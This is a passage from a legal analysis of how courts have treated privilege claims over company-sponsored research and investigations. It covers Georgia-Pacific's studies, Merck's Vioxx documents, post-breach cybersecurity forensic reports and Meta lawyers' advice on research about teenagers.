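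| Bogen (2011) | It was the main funder | No |
| Two by Brorby, Holm and others (2008, 2011) | It was the main funder | Yes |

As Justice Andrias (2013) wrote for the appeals court in the same case, the statement in the Simmons and Jones articles was false because Holm and the company's lawyer had both suggested revisions to the drafts. The word "grant" was also misleading, because there had been no grant proposals and Georgia-Pacific had hired David Bernstein, the lead author, by the hour. Bernstein had also testified for Union Carbide in asbestos cases and taken money from the lobbying arm of Quebec's chrysotile mines.

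The two courts disagree on whether Georgia-Pacific had named any of the authors as an expert witness in the New York cases. Heitler wrote that it had not, but Andrias wrote that it had listed Bernstein as one since 2009. If Andrias is right, readers of the later articles did not know that the lead author was also listed as an expert witness for the company.

### What the New York courts ordered

In 2011 lawyers for people suing Georgia-Pacific asked for everything in its files about the studies. The company handed over some documents but withheld others, claiming work-product protection for its exchanges with the experts and attorney-client privilege for its internal messages. The special master who supervised discovery told it to submit every document on its privilege log for in camera review and to give the plaintiffs the raw data.

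Georgia-Pacific first let her read its correspondence with the experts. She found it privileged, described the edits as "ministerial" and saw no sign that anyone had tried to change a result. This is the best evidence in the company's favour, but she had not read the internal messages, and Heitler could not tell whether she had seen the drafts of the Simmons and Jones articles.

Heitler rejected most of the plaintiffs' case for fraud. She found no basis for the claims that the company had withheld unfavourable studies or should have tested an original sample of the compound. She also thought poor disclosure was not enough, because a careful reader of the articles could have seen how involved Georgia-Pacific was. But she was persuaded by Holm's testimony about the lawyer, together with two printed statements that the company had no part in the manuscripts. She ordered in camera review of the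 internal messages about all eight articles.

The appeals court upheld the order on June 6, 2013. Andrias relied on a longer list of omissions, including Bernstein's work as a witness. Under *Zolin*, those omissions were enough to justify in camera review. Neither court decided that Georgia-Pacific had committed fraud, although summaries of the case can give that impression.

Heitler accepted that Georgia-Pacific had commissioned the studies for litigation, which Boyle had refused to accept about Special Projects. Heitler also acknowledged that New York courts usually protect the work of consulting experts. But Georgia-Pacific had published the conclusions and said it planned to use them in court, so she held that it had waived any protection for the raw data behind them. Andrias added that the plaintiffs had a substantial need for the data, because repeating the studies would take a great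 deal of time and money, and it might be impossible to repeat them exactly.

The company therefore had to produce its microscope images, measurements and calculations. It could still withhold its lawyers' and consultants' notes and opinions, at least for now. It had already given the plaintiffs the data while its appeal was pending, and the ruling let them keep it.

Georgia-Pacific also tried to correct some of the disclosures. According to Andrias, the corrections still left out the in-house lawyer's role and did not make clear that Bernstein had been an expert witness before the first article on the recreated compound appeared in 2008. A scientist who read only the corrections would not have learned of the lawyer's role, which troubled both courts most. New York judges have continued to cite the decision on the crime-fraud exception, for example in *New York Tile Wholesale Corp. v Herrick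 Feinstein, LLP* (2022).

### Merck and the Vioxx papers

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By the end of March 2007, the company faced about 27,250 lawsuits, its lawyer told the court (*Status Conference Before the Honorable Eldon E. Fallon*, 2007). Merck gave the plaintiffs in the federal cases more than two million documents but withheld about 30,000 as privileged, totaling nearly 500,000 pages. Most of the withheld documents were emails and their attachments.

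In *In re Vioxx*, Judge Eldon Fallon (2007) described going through all 81 boxes himself in April 2006. To read every page in a month, he would have had to read more than 16,000 a day. He upheld only 491 of the privilege claims, according to *Court's In Camera Privilege Review Found Only 491 Documents Privileged* (2006). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, found his review procedure inadequate and suggested that he re-examine a sample of 2,000 documents.

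Fallon gave the job to a special master, Paul Rice, a law professor who had written a treatise on attorney-client privilege. Rice wrote in *Managing the Unmanageable* (2009) that the judge had seen the same documents in different contexts and sometimes ruled on them differently. Rice had paralegals enter his decisions in a spreadsheet to find such conflicts before he issued his rulings.

### When is an edit legal advice?

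Rice applied the primary-purpose test to each document, or to each part of it that Merck wanted to withhold. He could rarely ask what a lawyer had been thinking, so he looked for outward signs.

Rice first looked at who had received each draft. If an employee sent a draft only to a lawyer, he assumed that the employee wanted legal advice. If the draft went to lawyers, scientists and marketing staff at once for comment, he assumed that it had a mixed purpose and was not privileged. Merck could try to rebut that assumption by showing that the others had received the draft only to learn what advice the company was seeking.

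Next he considered what kind of text the lawyer had edited. Lawyers normally tidy the grammar and structure of contracts and patent applications, so he accepted even extensive changes to these as legal work. For scientific reports, journal articles and study proposals, he accepted small corrections but asked Merck to explain larger ones. He had found lawyers adding paragraphs and references to other drugs, and cutting whole sections. When a lawyer commented on the science as a scientist would, Merck had to prove that the comment's main purpose was legal.

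He then separated legal advice from the rest of a document where he could. In April 2002, for example, a Merck employee sent a draft journal article on cardiovascular risk to a colleague and to Joanne Lahner, Merck's main regulatory lawyer for Vioxx. Merck withheld the entire draft, but Rice ruled that it had to produce the draft and could black out only the lawyer's comments, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Special Master Recommended Ruling* (2007).

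Rice's rulings were tentative at first, and Merck had a week or two to supply evidence. It had filed no affidavits supporting individual claims. Once Merck explained particular documents, Rice reversed many of his initial refusals.

Rice observed that Merck could have protected some messages by sending the lawyer the same content in a separate email or a blind copy. Under this method, a company can improve its position just by changing how it emails its lawyers, but the benefit is limited because the other recipients' copies remain open to discovery.

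### The results

Rice reviewed 1,947 documents that Merck had chosen and 501 that the plaintiffs had chosen. Among the first thirty documents on the plaintiffs' list, he upheld Merck's claim in full for seven, upheld it in part for sixteen and rejected it for seven. These thirty are not a random sample, since many concern the same few drafts, but they suggest that a claim over a scientific text was more likely to be upheld in part than in full.

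Merck objected to some of the rulings. Fallon was a little more generous than Rice, giving Merck more protection for twelve of the first forty documents in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Court's Rulings on Merck's Objections to the Special Master's Recommendations* (2007). In one instance, an employee had outlined a new design after earlier proposals failed and asked a lawyer for his thoughts. Rice could not tell whether the employee wanted legal or scientific input, and denied privilege for both the email and the attached proposal. Fallon held that the email was privileged but the proposal was not, because a non-lawyer had written the proposal and no lawyer had changed it.

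The review took three months and cost more than $400,000, or about $160 a document. The two sides split the cost equally. At that rate, reviewing the rest of the 30,000 documents would have cost over $4 million. Fallon instead ordered Merck to apply the sample rulings to the remaining documents itself by September 15, 2007. The parties settled before anyone had checked whether Merck was applying them correctly. McGuireWoods reported that in May 2008 a federal court in Florida used Rice's approach to reject many of AstraZeneca's privilege claims in lawsuits over the drug Seroquel.

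### Merck's arguments for wider protection

Merck argued that the Food and Drug Administration regulates drug companies so closely that almost anything they write can have legal consequences. Rice partly accepted this, since a lawyer who edits a television advertisement for a drug may well be applying the regulations. But nearly everything that left Merck passed through its legal department, so accepting the argument in full would have shielded most of the company's internal communications, and probably those of most other drug makers.

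The company also objected that plaintiffs could compare an early draft with the published version and work out what the lawyers had advised. Rice saw some truth in this, but people other than the lawyers might have made the changes, and a company's decision is not privileged merely because it follows legal advice.

He was especially concerned that Lahner could hold back an article until its authors dealt with her "mandatory comments". He thought this made her more like an executive than an adviser. He pointed out that the tobacco industry had also handed decisions about research to lawyers and had failed to keep those decisions secret.

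David Alden, a partner at Jones Day who had worked on the federal racketeering case against the cigarette makers, thought Rice had asked too much. He argued that some in-house lawyers give only legal advice, and their colleagues stop saying explicitly that they are asking for it. He added that investigating thousands of short emails is very expensive, while the other side can challenge them all at little cost. He noted that Merck had withheld only 1.5% of its documents, and he preferred a monthly limit on challenges, like the one in the racketeering case.

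Alden is right about the cost, and a limit would have forced the plaintiffs to choose. But the 1.5% figure is weak evidence of whether Merck withheld the right documents. Alden also complained that Rice demanded "clear" proof from in-house lawyers. Rice did quote a passage requiring it, but elsewhere he cited the ordinary civil standard, which requires a company to show that its claim is more likely than not valid.

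### How close were these cases to the tobacco arrangement?

| | Special Projects | Georgia-Pacific | Merck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the research? | The industry's lawyers | The company, for its defence in court, with an in-house lawyer supervising | The company, as part of its drug business |
| Was it meant for publication? | Yes | Yes, in at least eight articles | Often |
| Could the court separate the science from the advice? | The results were already public; the dispute was over the lawyers' letters | Yes: data produced, notes withheld | Usually: text produced, comments blacked out |

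Georgia-Pacific came closer to the tobacco model. Its work-product claim was stronger than Liggett's because the trial judge believed that it wanted the studies for lawsuits, but it still lost protection for the underlying data because it had published its conclusions. Publication hurt Liggett for a different reason, by undercutting its claim that Special Projects were for litigation.

The science was easier to separate from the legal advice in the two later cases. A microscope image means the same thing without a lawyer's note beside it, and a draft article is still readable with the comments blacked out. The tobacco lawyers' letters were harder to divide because they were mainly about which research to do.

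But the Georgia-Pacific order covers only studies that the company had published or was going to publish. If a manufacturer commissioned ten studies through counsel and published the two it liked, the same reasoning would require it to produce the data from those two. To get the other eight, a plaintiff would need a different argument, such as substantial need, and would first have to find out that the studies existed.

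## Are cybersecurity reports ordered by outside counsel privileged?

Georgia-Pacific could have defended its lawsuits without paying for new studies, but a company whose customers' data has been stolen has to investigate whether or not anyone sues, because it cannot keep the hackers out until it knows how they got in. It also has good reason to expect lawsuits, so the investigation helps both its IT staff and its defence lawyers. Companies try to protect the resulting reports from disclosure by having an outside law firm order them. US courts have sometimes accepted this, but companies lost three prominent disputes over such reports in 2020 and 2021.

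### The usual arrangement

After a breach, a company often calls a law firm before anyone else. The law firm, the company and a forensic firm then sign a three-way contract. The lawyers direct the forensic firm's specialists, who reconstruct the attack from computer logs and copies of disks. The specialists send their report to the law firm, which decides who else may read it.

According to industry figures cited in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018, and outside counsel directed 49% of the investigations that the forensic firm CrowdStrike carried out in 2020. Insurers helped spread the practice. One investigator said that the emergency number on a cyber-insurance policy often connects the customer directly to a law firm, and that privilege was one of the main selling points.

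The company can claim attorney-client privilege on the *Kovel* theory that the forensic firm helps the lawyers understand the facts, and work-product protection because it expects lawsuits. Judges look at who hired, supervised and paid the forensic firm, what the contract asked it to do, what its report contains and who read it. They weigh these facts differently from case to case, so even experienced lawyers have trouble predicting the result.

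### How Capital One lost

In July 2019 the US bank Capital One confirmed that a hacker had broken into its systems. The hacker had taken the personal data of about 100 million customers. On July 20 the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later both signed an agreement with Mandiant, a forensic firm.

But Capital One had already had a contract with Mandiant since November 2015. Under a work order from January 2019, Mandiant had agreed to respond to any security incident, analyse the evidence, help repair the damage and write a final report. The bank had paid a retainer for this and recorded it as a "business critical" expense.

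The July agreement covered the same services on the same payment terms. The main changes were that Debevoise would direct the work and that Mandiant would deliver its report to Debevoise instead of the bank. Two days later the parties added penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weak points.

Mandiant finished its report on September 4. The report went first to Debevoise and then to the bank's legal department, its board, four regulators, its outside auditor, about 50 employees and a shared email inbox. Capital One paid Mandiant from the existing retainer until that ran out, and then from its cybersecurity budget. It later reclassified those payments as legal expenses.

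Customers sued Capital One and asked for the report. On May 26, 2020, a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over (Byte Back, *Breach Report in Capital One Litigation Not Privileged*, 2020). Capital One objected, arguing only that the report was protected as work product, and Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order a month later in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020).

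Trenga applied a two-part test. He first asked whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which nobody disputed. He then asked whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit, and Capital One had to prove that it would not have.

The bank argued that the second part did not apply to a document created after the threat of litigation arose. It had accepted both parts of the test earlier in the case, and Trenga held that both applied. His reading seems right. A company that loses millions of customers' records can nearly always expect a lawsuit, so under the bank's version almost any report on a large breach would qualify for protection.

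Capital One also said that Mandiant would have focused on repairs if the bank had hired it for business reasons. Trenga found this "hollow" because the two contracts described identical services. The bank's own cybersecurity team had written a separate report that was short and somewhat conclusory, but no evidence suggested that Mandiant would have written a similar one for the bank.

Finally, the bank objected that the magistrate judge had relied on who received the report. Trenga replied that the wide circulation was evidence of why the bank had wanted the report. He did not decide whether sharing it had also waived the protection.

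The January 2019 work order was probably the most damaging evidence. Capital One had arranged for this kind of report six months before it discovered the breach, so it could not easily argue later that only the lawsuits had made the report necessary.

### Five rulings compared

| Case | Contract | Who paid | Who received the findings | Second investigation | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
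| Target (2015) | Outside counsel hired its own Verizon team | Not discussed | Lawyers and a task force assisting them | Yes, by another Verizon team, with a report the plaintiffs received | Mostly |
| Experian (2017) | Mandiant's work on the breach was separate from its earlier work for Experian | Not discussed | Outside counsel; the internal response team saw a redacted version | Yes, an internal one | Yes |
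| Capital One (2020) | New agreement with the same services as the old one | The bank's retainer, then its cybersecurity budget | Counsel, board, regulators, auditor and about 50 employees | Only a short internal report | No |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Outside counsel hired Duff & Phelps | Not discussed | Counsel, some leaders and IT staff, and the FBI | Claimed but not proved | No |
| Rutter's (2021) | Counsel hired a firm to find out whether a breach had occurred | Rutter's, directly | Rutter's, directly from the forensic firm | None reported | No |

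Experian and Capital One had both used Mandiant before their breaches, but the court in California accepted that Mandiant's work for Experian's lawyers was separate. It reasoned that if Experian had wanted the report mainly for repairs, its internal response team would have received the full version. Judge Trenga, in the Capital One case, noted that the California court had not compared Experian's old and new contracts with Mandiant in detail. Experian might have lost if the court had done so.

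Different legal tests may also have contributed. Federal courts in Virginia, where Capital One's case was heard, ask whether litigation was the "driving force" behind a document, while those in California do not require it to be the main reason. But both ask whether the company would have produced a similar document anyway, so the evidence on that point probably mattered more.

Rutter's lost partly because of how its lawyers had worded the contract with the forensic firm. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, the contract implied that counsel did not yet know whether anyone had breached the company's systems. The court therefore concluded that the company could not have been expecting litigation, despite testimony implying that the parties already knew about the breach. The forensic firm also looked less like an adviser to the lawyers because it had worked alongside the company's IT staff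 and met with the company many times.

A company may be more likely to keep a report privileged if its lawyers ask a narrow question. In 2021 a federal court in Maryland upheld privilege for documents that IBM had prepared for the hotel company Marriott's lawyers after a breach. The court found that IBM had helped with a "precise, limited problem", namely how Marriott should respond to regulators and expected lawsuits. It ruled this way even though IBM's report included security recommendations, which have counted against companies in other cases.

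### When are there really two investigations?

A company can try to meet the "similar form" test by running a two-track investigation, with one inquiry for business use and a separate inquiry into the same event for counsel. If the business inquiry explains what happened and how to fix it, the company can argue that it would not have needed counsel's inquiry without a lawsuit.

The retailer Target succeeded with this argument after hackers attacked it in 2013. Customers and banks sued, and the plaintiffs contested 370 entries on Target's privilege log. They argued that Target would have had to investigate anyway to reassure its customers and prevent another attack. Target replied that one Verizon team had investigated for the credit card companies and that its outside counsel had hired a second Verizon team. The two teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation with each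 other. Target also had a task force that gathered information for its lawyers.

In *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015), Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes reviewed a sample of the material in camera and upheld most of the privilege claims still in dispute. He rejected the claim over the chief executive's updates to the board because they concerned Target's business interests and contained no legal advice.

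The unprotected investigation helped Target in another way. Target had given the plaintiffs the report for the card companies and exact copies of data from its systems. Keyes held that they could learn from these how the breach had happened, so they had no substantial need for the lawyers' material. Plaintiffs in other breach cases may also struggle to show substantial need, since they can usually obtain the underlying logs and network diagrams.

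The law firm Clark Hill claimed to have done much the same. Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident, had hired the firm to help with an asylum petition. A hacker broke into the firm's servers and published Guo's confidential information, according to Hunton's *D.C. Court Rejects Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Protections in Data Breach*. Guo sued, and in *Wengui v. Clark Hill* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021) he asked for all reports of the firm's forensic investigation.

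Clark Hill claimed that its usual security company, eSentire, had investigated the attack for business purposes, while Duff & Phelps had worked on a separate track for outside counsel (Pastore, Dembosky and colleagues, 2021, *Court Chips Away at Privilege Protections for Cyber Forensic Reports*). But it offered no evidence that eSentire had produced any findings of its own (Proskauer, *Lessons from Wengui v. Clark Hill*). The Duff & Phelps report was the only comprehensive account of the attack. It included advice on repairs, and Clark Hill gave it to IT staff and the FBI as well as to lawyers.

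Judge James Boasberg ordered Clark Hill to produce the report. He also rejected attorney-client privilege because he thought the firm had really wanted Duff & Phelps's cybersecurity expertise, not its help in obtaining legal advice. Clark Hill might have won if eSentire had written a full report, but Guo would then have received that report instead.

A LexBlog post after the ruling advised companies to leave repair recommendations out of the lawyers' report and to use it only for litigation. This is sensible advice on privilege, but it works only if someone else tells the IT staff what to fix. If a company skips the separate business investigation to save money, the lawyers' report becomes the only useful one, and a judge can fairly conclude that the company would have needed it even without litigation.

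Few companies seem to pay for two-track investigations. The lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed did not recommend them as a way to protect privilege, and several considered them too expensive. Target was unusual because the card industry's rules already required an investigation. One lawyer thought others had misread the case as a strategy for companies in general.

### Security tests before a breach

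Companies have had much less success withholding security tests done before an attack. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross discovered a breach in 2015 and tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. A federal court in Oregon called the audits "normal business functions" and held that having lawyers supervise them made no difference. Earlier in the same case, the court had refused to protect Mandiant's investigation of the breach. Mandiant was already reviewing Premera's systems when it found the breach, and its work barely changed afterward except that outside counsel supervised it.

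Work-product protection is especially hard to get at this stage, because a company with no known breach usually has no reason to expect a particular lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege can apply if a specialist helps a lawyer answer a legal question. In 2019 a federal court in Georgia protected a consultant's communications with lawyers for the restaurant chain Arby's. The lawyers had hired the consultant solely to help them judge whether Arby's complied with the payment card industry's security standard. A general search for security weaknesses would not qualify on that reasoning, even if the company later showed the results to a lawyer.

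### Australia and Canada

Australian courts ask whether a document's dominant purpose was legal advice or litigation, much as English courts have done for litigation since *Waugh*. In *Singtel Optus Pty Ltd v Robertson* (2024), the Full Federal Court refused to protect the accounting firm Deloitte's report on a 2022 breach at the telephone company Optus. Optus had publicly announced the review as a way to understand the attack and prevent another, which made it hard to argue later that the dominant purpose was legal advice.

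In *McClure v Medibank Private Limited* (2025), the Federal Court similarly rejected the health insurer Medibank's claim of privilege over three Deloitte reports, which also served to reassure the public and satisfy a regulator. It upheld the claim for some documents from other security consultants. Judges in the US give less weight to public announcements, although one federal court in Virginia counted them against the insurer Dominion Dental in 2019.

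Privacy regulators in Ontario and British Columbia investigated a breach at the medical testing company LifeLabs and wanted to publish their findings. LifeLabs objected that some of the information came from privileged documents. In *LifeLabs LP v. Information and Privacy Commissioner (Ontario)* (2024), an Ontario court ruled that the company could not put facts it had a legal duty to give the regulators into privileged documents and then withhold them. This rule is close to the American one in *Upjohn* but more useful to a regulator that can demand the facts directly.

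### Why FirstEnergy kept its investigation secret

US courts can be much more protective when lawyers investigate whether their client broke the law. In July 2020 federal prosecutors charged the Ohio politician Larry Householder in a bribery case. The electricity company FirstEnergy had allegedly given millions of dollars to his campaign funds in exchange for a law that included a $1.3 billion bailout. FirstEnergy's share price fell 45% the day after the charges became public. Within a week, the company had hired the law firm Jones Day to investigate, and a committee of its board had hired Squire Patton Boggs.

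Shareholders sued and demanded everything from both investigations. A trial judge ordered FirstEnergy to comply, partly because it had used the findings to make business and employment decisions. The company asked the federal appeals court for Ohio to intervene, and the court paused the order because disclosure would cause irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Historic Bribery Case's Privilege Battle Boosts Corporate Probes*.

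The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit vacated the order in *In re FirstEnergy Corp.* on October 3, 2025. It held that attorney-client privilege depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, not on what it later does with that advice. Work-product protection also applied, because FirstEnergy faced criminal subpoenas and, soon after, eight civil lawsuits. The company did not lose that protection by sharing material with its auditor, since an auditor is not an opponent in litigation.

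The *FirstEnergy* ruling is in some tension with *Capital One*, where Trenga used the later circulation of the report as evidence of its purpose. A hacked company in Ohio can now argue that its lawyers' report is protected even if its managers also read it. But that argument would not have solved Capital One's main problem, which was that it had arranged for its report before the breach. In *FirstEnergy*, by contrast, the shareholders conceded that the company would not have investigated without the criminal case.

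FirstEnergy's lawyers also had a different job from Mandiant's investigators, who had to determine how a hacker had got past a bank's defences. The lawyers had to determine what FirstEnergy's executives had done, whether it was legal and what penalties might follow. The Sixth Circuit repeated that a lawyer cannot hide a fact merely by telling it to a client, but it found that the facts in FirstEnergy's investigations were closely tied to the legal analysis. A company would have trouble showing the same for a technical report that its engineers could use without a lawyer.

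### What lawyers did after *Capital One*

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how these rulings affected security. Between 2020 and 2022, they held 30- to 60-minute video interviews with 69 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They did not record the interviews because early participants were uncomfortable with it. Instead, one researcher took notes while another asked questions, and they later sent participants a summary to check.

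None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged the forensic firm to write a final report, and about half usually told it not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer said he received written reports about 75% of the time before *Capital One* and at most 25% of the time afterward. These are personal estimates, but several lawyers cited the ruling as their reason for avoiding written reports. Plaintiffs cannot obtain a report that was never written, and J. Kendrick Wells wanted fewer research reports at Brown & Williamson in the 1980s for the same reason.

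When lawyers did allow a report, they usually helped draft it. One lawyer told investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days because they did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable.

Many lawyers also kept recommendations out of the report. One explained that if a forensic firm listed nine ways to improve security, the client adopted only three, and hackers returned through a gap that one of the other six would have closed, a plaintiff could use the list to show negligence. Some lawyers therefore preferred to pass on the advice by telephone or summarise it in their own memo. Investigators complained that lawyers made mistakes when relaying advice, and one pointed out that nobody could read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block.

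Most lawyers also limited important discussions during the investigation to a small group of decision-makers. Employees who knew the company's systems best might have to leave a call as soon as they had answered the lawyers' questions. Insurers almost never received written findings, even though they were often paying for the work. One broker said lawyers showed insurers slides but would not let them take copies or photographs.

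The investigators thought all this made companies less safe. An IT director who wants money for better defences has a weaker case if the outside experts' advice is not in writing, and staff who join later may never hear it. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a written report when the client had good security, so the worst failures tended to be the least documented.

The study is good evidence that lawyers do these things and why, but weaker evidence of the damage, because the researchers did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more attacks. They acknowledged that interviews cannot show how common a practice is. Some participants also had something to gain, since forensic firms often hope to sell further services and specialised law firms benefit from being in charge.

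### Do companies need privacy to investigate candidly?

Many lawyers would blame the courts for the missing reports. Michael Gottlieb, a partner at a US law firm, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Target Privilege Decision Delivers Guidance for Post-Data Breach Internal Investigations* that hacked companies have a "legitimate need" to investigate under privilege. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) argue that lawsuits and regulators are straining the privilege and exposing victims of cyberattacks to more risk. They criticise the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, for seeking information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that was the victim of a cyberattack.

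Early theories about a breach are often wrong, so lawyers have a fair reason to be careful about written speculation. In one case, a chief executive decided that hackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that the attack began before anyone compromised that machine. An email stating the executive's theory as fact could have misled a jury.

Capital One's more practical complaint was that the magistrate judge's order would discourage companies from keeping a forensic firm on retainer, or would force them to hire an unfamiliar one in an emergency. Trenga answered that companies could use separate contracts or separate teams. Companies can do this, but a new team has to learn how the network works while the hackers may still be inside it. Several investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that having to learn the network slowed them down.

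Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting records of the response to a breach whether or not a lawyer took part, and letting companies share them without waiving that protection. In return, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence. A plaintiff would lose the company's own analysis of its mistakes but would have reliable data to give to another expert.

The interviews only partly support the argument for candour, because weak protection seems to have affected what companies wrote down more than whether they investigated. Lawyers can rarely keep security tests done before a breach privileged, but most participants thought companies ran them anyway because the benefits outweighed the legal risk. After *Capital One* made privilege less certain, companies still investigated breaches but recorded less of what they found.

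## What did courts decide about Meta's lawyers and its research on teenagers?

Lawyers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, advised the company's own researchers on studies of how its products affect teenagers. Between October 2025 and January 2026, three judges ruled on the same four documents about this advice and disagreed. Unlike the cybersecurity cases, in which lawyers worked with outside experts investigating past attacks, this dispute concerns lawyers' influence on internal safety research. That makes it a useful guide to what might happen at an AI developer, as does the fact that Meta itself develops AI models.

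### What former researchers told the Senate

In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published a series of articles on Facebook after disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Meta then changed how it handled research on sensitive subjects. According to Savage in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, an internal document explained that Meta had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of doing and sharing such research.

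Cayce Savage and Jason Sattizahn had both studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality products. They testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 9, 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025), and answered senators' questions in writing.

Sattizahn wrote in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that after Haugen's disclosures, lawyers reviewed nearly every report he published at Meta and edited the results. He wrote that they told him he could not do some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and that they told him how to analyse data and who could read his findings.

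Savage had to show a lawyer everything she wrote before sharing it with anyone but her manager. Her job was to study young users, and Meta was preparing to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10. But she wrote that the lawyers never let her do research with children under 13, so she read public app reviews to learn how children were being harmed.

Meta denied these accounts. It told the *Washington Post* that its lawyers offered advice but never edited research results, and that research leaders decided which studies to pursue. A spokesman added that Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that he and five other whistleblowers had done many of those studies under the lawyers' restrictions.

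The two sides contradict each other about editing, but they may disagree less than it seems about who made the decisions. Savage wrote that research managers repeatedly told her team to defer to the lawyers. If managers always follow a lawyer's advice, the lawyer has a veto in practice, even if company rules make the advice optional. Merck's regulatory lawyer had similar power over journal articles through her "mandatory comments".

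The researchers' main complaint was that lawyers had kept Meta from learning about harm or recording it clearly. Sattizahn thought the purpose was to let the company deny knowing about the harm. This differs from accusing Meta of hiding finished studies behind legal privilege, although privilege was also part of the dispute. Meta said there was nothing controversial about its lawyers advising researchers on privilege.

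### The four documents

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. In 2025 the District's lawyers told Meta that four documents it had handed over might contain legal advice. Meta took the documents back and claimed that attorney-client privilege and work-product protection covered them. This gave the District an unusual advantage, because its lawyers had read the documents and could argue from memory.

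In the documents, which date from November 2022 to July 2023, Meta researchers tell each other what the company's lawyers have advised. Three concern a study called MYST. The table combines descriptions by Judge Yvonne Williams, who heard the District's case, with findings by Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California.

| Document | Advice the researchers described, according to Williams | What happened to the text, according to Kang |
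|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them | The researchers discussed changes but did not make them in the end |
| 3 | Block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of lawsuits | The study documents changed, but earlier versions survived |
| 4 | Change a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | The slides changed, but earlier versions survived |

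Meta was already facing many lawsuits on the same subject when its lawyers gave this advice. The federal courts had grouped these cases before one judge in California in October 2022, through a procedure called multidistrict litigation.

### Why the D.C. court ordered disclosure

Williams sits on the D.C. Superior Court, the District's local trial court. She read the documents in camera and ruled on October 23, 2025, in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

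The two sides seemed to agree that the documents were generally privileged, so Williams assumed they were. She therefore did not have to decide whether the lawyers had been giving legal or business advice.

The District argued that Meta had waived its privilege when a senior executive, in an October 2021 interview, denied that the company commissioned research and then brushed it "under the carpet" if it disliked the results. The District also cited testimony by Meta's researchers that, in its view, contradicted their own messages. Williams rejected both arguments because neither the executive nor the researchers had revealed any specific legal advice.

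Williams based her ruling on the crime-fraud exception, which in the District also covers other serious misconduct. To reduce Meta's liability, the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research during a lawsuit about the same subject. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, but noted that she was not deciding whether it had done so.

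Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Meta asked Williams to reconsider, but she refused on January 5, 2026, saying the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026). Her second reason was that the messages, taken as true, were direct evidence of consumer fraud.

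The second reason seems weaker than the first. Evidence that a company deceived its customers may well appear in a letter to its lawyer, and the letter can still be privileged if the company was not using the lawyer to carry out the deception.

### Why two California courts refused

A week later, on January 12, Kang reached the opposite conclusion in the multidistrict litigation. He agreed with the plaintiffs that a client can lose the privilege if a lawyer advises it to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence, but he found that nobody had done either (quoted in Berman, 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*).

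Meta had produced seven versions of the MYST study and confirmed that it still had the versions from before the lawyers' advice. It also had the original slides for the presentation. Comparing the versions would show what had changed. Kang ordered Meta to produce the earlier texts, some of which it had not handed over, and let it withhold the messages about the lawyers' advice. He warned that if the earlier versions turned out not to exist, "a fundamental premise" of his ruling would be gone, and he left the plaintiffs free to try again.

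On January 15 a state court in Los Angeles handling a separate group of lawsuits also refused to apply the exception. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it. The company must not destroy evidence of the research or conceal it in litigation. Plaintiffs may tell a jury that Meta changed a study or kept it private, but may not see the legal advice behind that decision.

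This view is much more favourable to companies than the tobacco rulings. Boyle and Gehan thought that lawyers who chose research projects were doing a scientist's or an executive's job. The Los Angeles court's list of protected subjects covers much of what the cigarette makers' lawyers wrote to each other about Special Projects.

Kang attributed part of his disagreement with Williams to differences between D.C. and Ninth Circuit law. He also considered sworn statements from the employees involved that no lawyer had told them to delete or alter research data, results or conclusions. Williams declined to consider that evidence. The statements may be accurate but omit something important, because a lawyer can remove a statistic from a slide without changing the underlying data.

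The earlier versions survived, which is a good answer to the charge that Meta destroyed evidence. It is a less complete answer for Document 3, which concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign a study. An early draft of a study plan can show which questions the researchers dropped, but not what the answers would have been. The plaintiffs also did not have all the surviving versions before they fought over these messages, and without the messages they might not have known there was anything to compare.

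### Was it ordinary legal advice?

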